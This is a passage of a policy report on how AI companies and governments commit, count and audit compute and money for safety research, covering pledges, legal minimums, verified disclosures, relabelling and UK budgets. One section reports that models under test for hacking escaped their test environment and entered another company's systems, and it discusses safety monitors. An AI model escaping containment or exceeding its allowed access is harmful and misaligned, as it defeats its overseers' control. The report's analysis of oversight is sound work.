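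In the economic model of compute allocation, Gan found that when safety research gets a constant share, committing before its usefulness is known did only slightly worse than waiting to find out. This weakens an objection a company might raise, that it cannot sensibly commit years ahead because nobody knows yet which safety methods will work. The exception was safety research that also advances capability, where an early commitment can speed up the danger it was meant to reduce. A pledge can also allow for idle chips by letting the head of safety hand back what the team cannot use, as long as the request comes from the safety team.

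### What companies have promised since

On 29 September 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies signed a one-page accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", with President Donald Trump at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI.

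Each company promises four things, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

- It will have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and that stop models from hacking other systems.
- An internal team will make sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
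- An independent auditor or evaluator will assess the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports.

None of this sets an amount of money or compute for safety research. A company could keep all four promises without a safety research budget, as long as its existing controls worked. The promises would probably still create some demand for research, because monitoring a model's alignment is an unsolved problem, but a company that runs short of chips can cut safety research first.

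The accord provides for stronger checks than OpenAI's pledge, with both an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is equally weak on what happens if a company breaks its promises. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Trump also spoke of a committee of about 10 people to oversee the whole arrangement. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that it was a mistake to put "so much faith in self-policing". The reporters also found that companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before.

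*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the signatories, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the companies with accepting responsibility for safety. The accord leaves room for turning its four steps into law. If companies ever agree to a minimum for safety compute, the auditors and board committees could check that too, so the accord may prove more useful for the checks it sets up than for its pledges.

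Some companies have promised to slow down instead. On the day of the accord, Altman said on television that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". Anthropic went further on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model and usually takes a lot of compute.

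A delay of this kind protects time, but it protects compute only if the company also says how it will use the chips. For six weeks, chips meant for the new model could run safety experiments, but they could also serve customers or run smaller capability experiments, and Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research. Gan notes that Amodei has argued for using the time gained from slower development for safety research. That goal would become a set-aside only with a specified number of chip-hours and someone to count them.

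How Anthropic uses the six weeks matters more than the delay itself. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

### A legal minimum for safety compute

A legal minimum would still bind a company that abandoned its own policy. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, proposes what such a minimum might look like in the United States. It was published in August, a week after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter about pacing, or deliberately slowing the arrival of more capable AI. The team worked out its proposals in less than a week and calls them tentative.

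A company would have to devote minimum shares of its compute to two uses, for example 70 percent to serving outside customers and 25 percent to safety research that it publishes. Independent auditors with extensive access to the company would check the split, and the government would measure how capable the leading models were and adjust the minimums accordingly.

The two minimums leave 5 percent for everything else, including all unpublished capability research. In the illustrative company that Larsen and Dean describe, capability research takes 64 percent of compute and would have to shrink by more than nine-tenths. The company also leaves 7 percent of its compute idle, which brings the total to 102 percent when added to the minimums of 70 and 25 percent. Unless the law excluded idle chips from the base, the company would be in breach even if it stopped capability research altogether. A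 statute therefore needs to define its base as carefully as a pledge does.

The customer minimum also has a possible loophole. In Larsen and Dean's example, a small part of the compute that serves customers produces material the company later uses for training. A company under pressure could try to enlarge that part and still count it toward the minimum.

The 70 percent may not be needed. In Gan's model, a regulator limits how much service customers may lose. Within the baseline limit, a rule that shifts resources from serving customers to early safety research leaves the probability of catastrophe less than one percentage point higher than the best tested rule that also cuts capability research. When the probability at full speed is 25 percent, the first rule lowers it to 14 percent. If the model is roughly right, most of the benefit comes from the minimum for safety research, and a legislature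 could adopt that part alone.

The AI Futures Project wants the customer minimum for another reason, to buy time. Larsen and Dean estimate that holding capability research to 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, by about a year. They do not expect a year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable. People who doubt that such an explosion is close will see less value in the 70 percent but could still support the 25 percent.

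Lifland and colleagues regard the compute minimums as one step in a series. A simpler measure would be a temporary ban on improving the most advanced models, which a government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute for customers. An alternative to the minimums would let companies use only older models for AI research, perhaps ones that finished training at least nine months earlier. Ideally, Lifland and colleagues would limit risk itself, for instance to less than a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe a month, as estimated by independent assessors, and let each company choose the cheapest way to become safer. But such estimates are subjective, so a hostile or incompetent government could misuse them more easily than a count of chip-hours.

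The think tank IFP proposes that experts first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what thresholds. The government would set no minimum in advance. It would act only when a company crosses a threshold, by encouraging the company to move resources from that research to customers and new applications, or to work that makes further automation safer. Companies would bear no extra expense while the risk is low, which fits the view that today's spending may be adequate for today's models. But like ptd's proposal to require 25 percent at a set level of capability, IFP's plan would start the extra research late.

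### Publishing the work so that nobody has to classify it

Any law that reserves compute for safety research gives companies a reason to relabel other work as safety. Westover and Sheffield suggest counting narrow safety work as capability work too if their definition of capability work proves too hard to apply. This rule would be simple and robust for a cap on research, but it would leave nothing to measure under a minimum for safety research.

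Lifland and colleagues propose that auditors check publication, so that they do not have to decide whether an experiment was really about safety. An auditor would identify the jobs that ran on the reserved 25 percent of compute and confirm that the company had published their code and outputs, with limited exceptions. A company that used the reserved compute to find a better training method would be revealing that method to its competitors, so it would have little reason to cheat. Outsiders could also spot flagrant cases.

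Publication would also reduce waste, because companies could use each other's results and would not have to pay to repeat experiments that had already failed elsewhere.

The rule has several serious drawbacks. The first is that some safety research is dangerous to publish. A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen may produce instructions for making one, and a study of how to get around a model's safeguards is also a guide to doing it. The exceptions are meant for such cases, but they bring back some of the judgement that the rule was meant to remove, because an auditor has to decide what is too dangerous to release. That question is at least narrower than what counts as safety, and a company would have to ask for each exception.

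Published outputs could also help competitors copy the model that produced them. Elsewhere in the same proposal, Lifland and colleagues worry about Chinese companies "distilling" American models, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. A company that used a quarter of its compute to produce public outputs from its best model could give competitors a very large supply of such answers. An exception for raw outputs would reduce this risk but make the results harder for researchers to check.

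The rule does nothing to ensure that the research is good. A company could run a huge, pointless experiment, publish all of it and meet its minimum. The chips it used would not be advancing capability in secret, so the rule would still slow the company down, but the experiment would contribute nothing to safety. The deterrent is also weak for a company that gives its models away and publishes its methods as a matter of strategy. It could do ordinary capability research on the reserved compute, publish it as usual and satisfy the auditor.

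A partial solution is to let specialists see more than the public does. In its plans for an agreement between the United States and China, the AI Futures Project describes a filtered form of transparency, in which researchers and chips stay inside a secure site, auditors can inspect the work, and partly redacted reports can leave. This would keep dangerous details and commercial secrets confidential, but the publication rule would lose much of its appeal, because competitors could no longer copy a capability result disguised as safety research and outside researchers could no longer expose it.

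Any compute minimum also depends on knowing about all of a company's chips. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost every such restriction requires regular audited reports of compute use, because a company could otherwise do the prohibited work on unmonitored chips.

### Competition with China

The main political objection is that an American minimum would help China. On the day of the accord, Trump said the race would have a winner and a loser, with no "second place", and promised not to restrict AI development.

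Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to distill and less advanced methods and models to steal. This is plausible while Chinese companies are behind, but it would no longer hold if they caught up and continued on their own.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China, and argues that this matters more than being a few months ahead in research. The United States could use twice as much compute for research as China does and still have plenty left for safety, security and customers. Rushing has also set OpenAI back by weeks or months through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. In addition, a lead is worth little if China can steal the models.

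Parrack's argument supports a moderate limit much better than it supports the 70 and 25 percent minimums. The table shows the ratio of American to Chinese compute for capability research if China uses half of its compute for that purpose. The second column compares the two countries, and the third compares a leading American laboratory with its Chinese counterpart, over which Parrack gives it an advantage of about 3.5 to 1.

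| Limit on American capability research | Countries (9 to 1) | Leading laboratories (3.5 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of compute | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 20% of compute | 3.6 | 1.4 |

With a 20 percent limit, the American side stays ahead in both comparisons. With a 5 percent limit, the United States as a whole falls slightly behind, and a leading American laboratory has about a third of its rival's research compute.

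The effect on speed would be smaller than the effect on compute, because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast. If the same relation holds in the other direction, an American laboratory under the 5 percent limit would do research about 0.6 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart. The American laboratory would start with better models, and both laboratories could use whatever other companies published under the 25 percent rule.

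Parrack also considers how the compute advantage could fail. China might pool its chips in one project while American companies keep theirs separate, American controls on chip exports might break down, or the United States might lose its lead by accident. These risks are all reasons for a minimum that a government can relax quickly. Lifland and colleagues want the minimums to change with measured capability, which would allow for that, but a minimum that is easy to relax in an emergency is also easier for lobbyists to weaken.

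The objection is mainly about the 70 percent. If a country required 25 percent for safety research and set no minimum for customers, its companies could take most of the difference from customer services. They would lose revenue, and perhaps some of the money for future chips, but they would not have to fall behind in research.

### The bills before Congress

Congress has not adopted such a minimum. Duball writes that Congress is at an impasse over AI legislation, which Trump continues to oppose. The advocacy group ARI says that three states have laws on frontier developers' safety frameworks, and that the Trump administration has regularly been blocking model releases on criteria it has not specified.

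Three federal proposals had gone furthest by early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a comparison by the publication Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before it releases an advanced model.
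- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

These provisions regulate what companies may release and who pays for any damage. Unlike a set-aside, none of them reserves a fixed share of compute or sum of money for safety research. ARI's own blueprint for federal law takes a similar approach, with minimum standards that every developer's safety framework would have to meet.

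Such rules can still raise spending on safety. A company that cannot sell a model until it passes an evaluation will pay for the research it needs to pass, and a company that is liable for a rogue model will pay to prevent one. Unlike a fixed percentage, these rules lead the company to spend as much as the problem requires and give it no reason to pad its reported spending. But they give it no financial reason to research dangers that no evaluation can detect yet, or that would bankrupt it before anyone could sue.

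The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the compute proposals. A limit on capability growth would free some of the chips now used for capability research, but the company could then use them all to serve customers. Congress could prevent that by adding a minimum for safety research, and the government evaluators already working inside the companies would be well placed to check compliance.

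## Counting safety spending and detecting hidden reallocation

A company that must give a quarter of its compute to safety research can comply by doing more of that research or by changing what it counts, which is easier. Suppose a laboratory uses 6 of its 100 units of compute for safety research. It moves 3 of them to training a new model, and in the same three months it decides that a 3-unit project to make its coding assistant more reliable also counts as safety research. The laboratory still reports 6 percent, although its safety team has lost half its compute.

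This is *hidden reallocation*, which means moving resources away from a protected purpose while the reported figure stays the same. Governments have similarly met foreign aid targets by relabelling other spending as aid. A coding assistant that makes fewer mistakes is a little safer, so nobody in the example has to lie, and an honest auditor working from a vague definition could approve the figure.

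### Anthropic's estimate

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that safety work used about 6 percent of research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. IT之家 reports that the safety share was about 12 percent when counting only the research that AI systems carried out.

Anthropic did not count projects that improved both safety and capability as safety research, nor did it count the compute for safety classifiers, the models that screen conversations for misuse. It therefore calls the estimate conservative, which seems fair. But without knowing how much compute the mixed projects used, nobody can compare the 6 percent with a figure from a company that uses a looser definition. If mixed projects took another 10 percent of research compute, counting them would give 16 percent for the same week.

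One week is also a short period to report on when a company treats its compute as a single pool, because the safety share depends on what else is running. Suppose research uses 100 units, of which 6 go to safety and 40 to a large training run. When the run ends, the company gives those 40 units to customers. Safety research still has 6 units, but its share has risen from 6 to 10 percent because research now uses only 60. A figure as low as 6 percent gives little reason to suspect that Anthropic picked a flattering week, but a company with a minimum to meet would have a reason to pick one. Reporting on the whole year would remove that choice, and publishing chip-hours next to the percentage would show whether the safety team had gained any compute.

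Anthropic describes its measures as prototypes and accepts that comparing laboratories would require common methods and independent checks. According to Wheatley, Anthropic published its methods so that other laboratories could use them.

### What outsiders can estimate on their own

Outsiders can estimate a company's total compute much better than the share it uses for safety. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the group estimates the compute that five large developers use, which differs from what they own because some rent most of their chips. Such an estimate could reveal that a company had reported far too small a total. Epoch AI also breaks down spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers into research compute, other compute, staff and other costs. The breakdown has no category for safety, and Epoch AI cannot separate staff costs at Anthropic.

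*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimates how the safety share of each company's published research changes over time. It collects the title and date of each research output and uses a Gemini model to classify each one by title as safety, capabilities or something else. It cautions against comparing Google DeepMind with OpenAI and Anthropic, because adding a paper to an index is different from putting a post on the company's front page.

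The number of safety papers a company publishes is a poor guide to how much compute it uses for safety, because an essay and a month-long training experiment each count as one paper. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their best capability results unpublished, so the safety share of publications probably overstates the safety share of research. The count could still be useful as a warning. If a company reported that a steady 6 percent of its compute went to safety while its safety publications nearly stopped, somebody should ask how that compute was used.

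### How a verified disclosure would work

Larsen and Dean set out a more direct method, a regular audited report of compute use called *verified compute allocation disclosure* (VCAD). The process runs as follows:

1. **Log each workload.** The company records every job, the chip-hours it used, the type of chip and who started it. For research jobs, the record includes the code and data. For customer use, it includes whether the results feed into training.
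2. **Convert the chips to one unit.** Hours on different chips become, for example, the equivalent number of hours on Nvidia's H100.
3. **Classify the work.** AI systems and people sort the jobs by whether they help to advance capability.
4. **Estimate idle capacity.** This covers spare chips, downtime and new equipment that has not started work.
5. **Publish.** Perhaps every two weeks, the company releases the allocation, the methods and conversion ratios behind it, any unresolved discrepancies and an estimated error rate. It also describes around 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capability research.
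6. **Audit.** A third party verifies the disclosure.

An AI agent started for one purpose may launch further jobs, so the log has to show which jobs led to which others. Larsen and Dean want each research record to link to the agent that started the job and to any agents and workloads the job started in turn. Without those links, an auditor might see thousands of jobs and not know which project they belonged to.

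Converting hours on different chips into H100-hours also takes some judgement. Suppose a newer chip does the work of 2.5 H100s in training but of 4 H100s when it runs a finished model. A thousand hours on it could then count as 2,500 or 4,000 H100-hours. A company could shift its reported shares by several percentage points by choosing one ratio over the other, which is a good reason to publish the ratios and keep them the same from one report to the next.

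Anthropic already uses AI to classify research for another of its measures, the share of research that Claude leads. IT之家 reports that the company took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and grouped them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI systems did the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator graded the AI's part in them. A similar system could classify compute use as safety research or other work at a scale that human reviewers could not manage. But if the model consistently mislabeled other work as safety research, every disclosure would contain the same error, so auditors would need to check a sample of its labels by hand.

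Lifland explains that an auditor must establish both that the visible compute matches the claimed allocation and that the company has no hidden compute. Lifland thinks public disclosure is desirable but less essential than verification. That may be right for a government enforcing a limit, since it could read the audit in private. But only public opinion enforces a voluntary pledge, so publication matters much more in that case.

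### One set of records, several safety shares

Larsen and Dean illustrate the disclosure with an imaginary company.

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Capability research | 64% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Total | 100% |

Capability work comes to 64 + 2 = 66 percent. The 2 percent counts as capability work because the same chip-hours that serve a customer also help build the next model. Larsen and Dean describe the 2 percent as part of the compute that serves customers, but the shares add up to 100 only if it is added to the 19 percent, so customers receive 21 percent in all.

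"Other research" means research that does little or nothing for capability. It includes safety research with no capability benefit, but could also include some narrow product work, so pure safety research accounts for at most 4 percent. Even if the full 4 percent is safety research, the company could report quite different safety shares from the same records.

| What the company counts | Calculation | Safety share |
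|---|---|---|
| Other research, out of all compute | 4 / 100 | 4.0% |
| Other research, out of compute in use | 4 / 93 | 4.3% |
| Other research, out of research compute | 4 / 68 | 5.9% |
| Other research and classifiers, out of all compute | 8 / 100 | 8.0% |
| Other research and classifiers, out of research compute plus classifiers | 8 / 72 | 11.1% |

The 5.9 percent figure is the closest match to Anthropic's estimate, which also uses research compute as its base and excludes classifiers. A rival could advertise 11 percent while doing the same amount of safety research. A law or pledge would have to specify in advance which line of this table it uses, and a full disclosure would let readers calculate the others.

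### What an error of 6 percent would allow

Larsen and Dean do not think the basic version of VCAD could verify a slowdown, because a company under a strict limit would have strong reasons to find ways around it. With additional auditing measures, they argue, the error could stay at about 6 percent even under heavy pressure to cheat. (The match with Anthropic's 6 percent is a coincidence.)

That bound depends on the additional measures, so it does not apply to a company that publishes its own figures or to an auditor who only reads the company's logs. It also requires the auditor to account for chips the company rents as well as those it owns. Larsen and Dean published quickly and write that they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal, so the figure is better treated as a target for auditors than as a measured result.

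The bound's usefulness depends on what one wants to verify. Larsen and Dean want capability work to fall from 66 to 20 percent of compute. If the 6 percent means 6 percentage points of all compute, the true figure would be between 60 and 72 percent before the change and between 14 and 26 percent after it. These ranges don't overlap, so the fall would be clear despite the error.

Safety research is a much smaller quantity, so the same error is much larger in proportion. If a company reported 4 percent, the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 10 percent. Under a legal minimum of 25 percent, a company could deliver 19 percent and stay within the margin of error. At Anthropic's 2026 rate of spending, the missing 6 points would be worth about $2.4 billion a year, which appears to be more than the value of all its current safety compute.

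The 6 percent might instead be a relative error, so that a reported 25 percent meant at least 23.5 percent. That would be far more reassuring, but that accuracy is hard to achieve for a small category next to a large one. If just 2 percent of the example company's capability research were mislabeled as "other research", the "other research" figure would rise by about 1.3 points, or nearly a third, while the capability research figure would fall by only 2 percent.

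So auditors cannot assume that a method built to check a limit on capability research works equally well for a safety minimum. They would need to examine the reserved compute much more closely than the rest, though there is less of it.

### Research that serves both purposes

Some work would be hard to classify even with perfect records. Training models on human feedback began largely as alignment research, to get AI systems to do what people want, but it also helped turn models that only continued a text into chatbots that hundreds of millions of people use. Economists would call this commercial benefit a *spillover*, which here means the degree to which safety research also makes AI systems more capable. In Gan's model, strong spillover can make an early commitment to safety research harmful.

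In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues tested how far common safety benchmarks measure capability. They combined dozens of language models' results on standard capability tests into one score per model, then checked how closely results on each safety benchmark followed that score. Many followed it closely, including those on a well-known test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. A company could therefore train a bigger model, see its safety results improve and present ordinary progress as safety progress, which is the practice the title refers to. Results on some other benchmarks did not follow capability, and on tests of hazardous knowledge, more capable models tended to look more dangerous.

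A safety improvement can be real even when the correlation is high. For example, a model that knows more facts may mislead people less often. But if a problem shrinks anyway as models improve, money labelled for it adds little, and a protected budget would do more good elsewhere. The study's statistical test works on benchmarks rather than projects, so an auditor could not apply it directly to a list of recent experiments.

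Later proposals have dealt with the problem by choosing which kind of error to accept. Westover and Sheffield want a definition of capability work that holds up when companies redescribe what they do, leaves experts little to dispute, and ensures that limits on that work slow AI progress. Classifying everything an AI company does as capability work would meet these conditions but leave no exempt compute for safety research. Their narrower definition exempts some work but counts doubtful cases as capability.

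For a safety minimum, this strictness prevents a company from filling its quota with product improvements, but it can also exclude valuable research. A better way of training models to be honest might be among the most valuable safety research, yet it would not count if honesty also made the models more useful. A safety team that had to meet a quota might drop such a project for one that taught it less but counted because it didn't improve any product.

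Reporting mixed work as a separate category and leaving it out of the minimum would be simpler than giving it partial credit, which would start an argument over whether each project was 30 or 60 percent safety. Readers who think much of the mixed work is valuable could add it back, and a sudden move of projects from "mixed" to "safety" would be visible.

Measuring safety work by compute can also understate it. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that need little compute as negligible, which is sensible for a limit on capability research. But a small team that studies a model's reasoning by hand might do important safety work on very few chips. A company that counted only chip-hours could lay off half of that team without changing its reported share. Publishing the number of safety researchers alongside the compute would reveal the cut.

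### Whether running safety monitors counts

OpenAI added a large new safety cost in August 2026. The month before, models it was testing for hacking skills had escaped their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber risk. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also began monitoring its riskiest work with a new system. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the system adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covers, and that OpenAI will not bill customers for it.

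This 20 percent is not a fifth of OpenAI's compute. If the monitored work would otherwise be a share c of the company's compute, and all other work continues as before, monitoring takes up this share of the new total:

0.2c / (1 + 0.2c)

| Share of compute that the monitors cover | Share that monitoring uses |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0% |
| 30% | 5.7% |
| 100% | 16.7% |

A company that monitored 30 percent of its work would have a "safety share" about as large as Anthropic's, even if it employed no safety researchers. OpenAI's 2024 letter to US senators applied its earlier compute pledge to safety efforts across the company, and that wording seems broad enough to include such monitoring.

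Monitoring applies existing methods, whereas protected research funding is supposed to produce better ones. Monitoring is still useful, and a company that had to choose between monitors and another experiment might be right to choose the monitors. But counting the two kinds of spending together would create bad incentives. A company would earn more safety credit by doing more of the risky work that needs monitoring, and would lose credit if its engineers found a way to run the monitors at half the cost.

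The boundary between operating costs and research is workable. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's systems flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week and pass the 50 or so most urgent to people. Running that filter is an operating cost, while working out why an agent tried something dangerous and how to train the next model not to is research. VCAD's log lists monitoring as a separate job type and links each monitoring job to the work it monitors, so the company could report monitoring costs on a separate line.

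### Samples, penalties and publication

A company might misreport by relabeling capability research as something else in its records, or by using outside compute that it leaves out of them. Larsen and Dean point out that neither requires a plot by the chief executive. Staff under pressure to meet a target may classify work generously, and some may hide things from their managers.

Random samples are a cheap defence against relabelling. Larsen and Dean would choose the projects in proportion to the compute they use, so a large mislabelled project is more likely to come up than a small one. If a fraction f of the compute outside capability research has the wrong label, the chance that 30 independent draws include at least one mislabelled project is

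1 − (1 − f)^30

| Mislabelled share of that compute | Chance that the sample includes a case |
|---|---|
| 1% | 26% |
| 5% | 79% |
| 10% | 96% |

A company that mislabels a tenth of this compute would therefore be unlikely to get through one report undetected, and it would face a fresh sample every two weeks, or 26 a year. The calculation assumes that readers recognise every mislabelled project in the sample. If they miss half, the chance of detection per report falls from 96 percent to 79 percent. The company also writes the descriptions, and a skilled writer can make many experiments sound like safety research, so auditors should be able to open the code behind any description they doubt. Sampling cannot detect projects that are missing from the log.

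Under liability for false statements, a company can be punished for both unreported chips and wrong labels once someone finds out. Larsen and Dean suggest starting with the safety framework that companies must publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and then moving to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation. Financial disclosures could be a much stronger deterrent. As passed in 2025, SB 53 limits fines to $1 million per violation, while one percent of Anthropic's compute is worth about $400 million a year. A false statement in a company's financial filings can lead to lawsuits from investors and penalties for the executives who signed it. Larsen and Dean expect this risk would also make boards check the figures internally before publishing them.

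But courts punish clear falsehoods more readily than generous judgements. An executive who hid a data centre would be in serious legal trouble, while one who called a reliability project "safety research" could point to the definition and probably find an expert to agree. Liability therefore works best when the company has to make specific statements, such as that it did no capability research on another company's chips.

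Lifland and colleagues propose requiring companies to publish the work. This would deter relabelling more than liability would, but it would not address unreported chips.

Laboratories could borrow another inexpensive safeguard from financial accounting. When a company changes an accounting method, it normally restates earlier years so that investors can compare results over time. A laboratory that changed its definition of safety research could do the same and list every large project whose label had changed. The laboratory that swapped a safety project for a coding project would have to publish two figures for the quarter, 6 percent under the new definition and 3 percent under the old one.

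### Who controls what an auditor may publish

Outside reviewers with access to internal records can find errors that are invisible in a published total. In May 2026, METR (2026) released a review of the claims about AI systems automating research in Anthropic's February risk report. It found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer. METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged the risk report's evidence inadequate to establish this. A figure for safety compute depends on thousands of similarly small decisions about what to count.

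METR got much deeper access that autumn. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising.

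METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes terms that let Anthropic redact any information that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

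That is a legitimate reason, and a safety audit would face the same conflict because a list of a company's research projects is useful to its rivals. Even so, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow further progress and suggests that Congress subpoena the full assessment. The redactions also fit poorly with Anthropic's own call in September to "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows".

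Comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report suggests what readers can miss. The public version stated that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2, and said that this was more likely too high than too low but that a speed-up of more than 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

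A safety minimum would produce the same kind of borderline case. A company might announce that it had met its 25 percent minimum, while the confidential audit reported a best estimate of 25.2 percent, a wide margin of error and a dispute over one large project. The announcement could be true and still give the public the wrong impression.

The right to disclose that redactions exist is therefore valuable, because readers at least know that something is missing. For a safety set-aside, the auditor should also have the final say over publishing the share, the base, the definition, the margin of error and any disagreement with the company. None of these would help a competitor train a better model. The company could keep project details confidential, and a regulator could read the full version in private.

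Access can also end, since METR worked at Anthropic with the company's consent, and an evaluator who hopes to be invited back may hesitate to report an unwelcome finding. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, which would make it less dependent on any one group's judgement. Amodei wants the law to go further. The principles for legislation discussed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) include auditing and embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. Such a law would also need to specify what those evaluators may publish. An evaluator bound by an employee's duty of confidentiality could discover that the safety team had lost half its chips and be unable to tell anyone outside the company.

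## Government budget lines and how they are cut

Governments publish their budgets, which makes public money for AI safety research easier for outsiders to track than a company's use of its chips, but does not make the money safer. After a minister announces the funding, it passes through a finance ministry, a parliament, a department and often a separate funding body before it reaches researchers. Most of these bodies can cut it, delay it or move it to another purpose.

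### From an announcement to a signed grant

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, offered researchers up to £8.5 million for work on "systemic" AI safety, the study of how society can cope with AI risks such as deepfakes and cyberattacks. Little of this work would count as alignment research. The AI Safety Institute would run the scheme, according to the government's press release, *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*. Donelan's party lost a general election six weeks after the announcement.

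The new Labour government kept the scheme but opened only part of it. The first phase of the Systemic Safety Grants offered £4 million for around 20 projects of up to £200,000 each, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. Applications closed in late November, and the first awards were due in February 2025, nine months after Donelan's speech.

The other £4.5 million was intended for further phases that had not yet opened. A minister could have cut it by not opening the next phase, without having to cancel any grants or explain anything to researchers.

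In 2025 the institute also opened a £5 million Challenge Fund, again with grants of up to £200,000, for research on preventing misuse and keeping critical systems from failing. The government called this new funding, and it may well have been. To confirm that it wasn't an older, unspent £4.5 million under another name, an outsider would have to find out what happened to that older money.

The institute's largest research fund that year was the Alignment Project, backed by a coalition that included Anthropic, the donor Schmidt Sciences and Canada's AI safety institute. DSIT's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025) announced more than £15 million for the project, which offers grants of up to £1 million and up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon. Such a coalition can keep going if one backer leaves, but the announced total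 does not show how much the British government itself has to pay, so a cut to the public share would be hard to spot.

### The AI Security Institute's £240 million

The institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, gets its own budget through a spending review, in which the Treasury agrees budgets with every department for several years at once. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) covered day-to-day spending until 2028-29 and capital spending until 2029-30. Research counts as capital spending because the government treats it as an investment. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported £240 million for the institute, 12 percent of a £2 billion settlement for the government's AI plan.

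CaSE's *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025), from a group that campaigns for science funding, welcomed the first multi-year research budget since 2022 because it makes planning easier. For the institute, though, the settlement was fairly tight. In October 2025 DSIT (2025), the science and technology department that ran the institute, published these plans:

| | 2025-26 | 2026-27 | 2027-28 | 2028-29 | 2029-30 |
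|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £66m | £60m | £60m | £60m | £60m |
| ARIA, an agency for high-risk research | £184m | £220m | £300m | £300m | £400m |

According to a footnote, the institute's money is meant "to maintain current operations". If prices rise by 2 percent a year, £60 million in 2029-30 will buy about 16 percent less than £66 million did in 2025-26. The department's total research budget was to grow faster than prices over the same years. The government could therefore give the institute all the money it promised while safety research became a smaller share of the research it funded.

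The £60 million is a named budget line, but it is not ring-fenced. DSIT described its figures as "a guide" and kept the freedom to move money between years, reuse unspent programme money, and take money from work that was not delivering.

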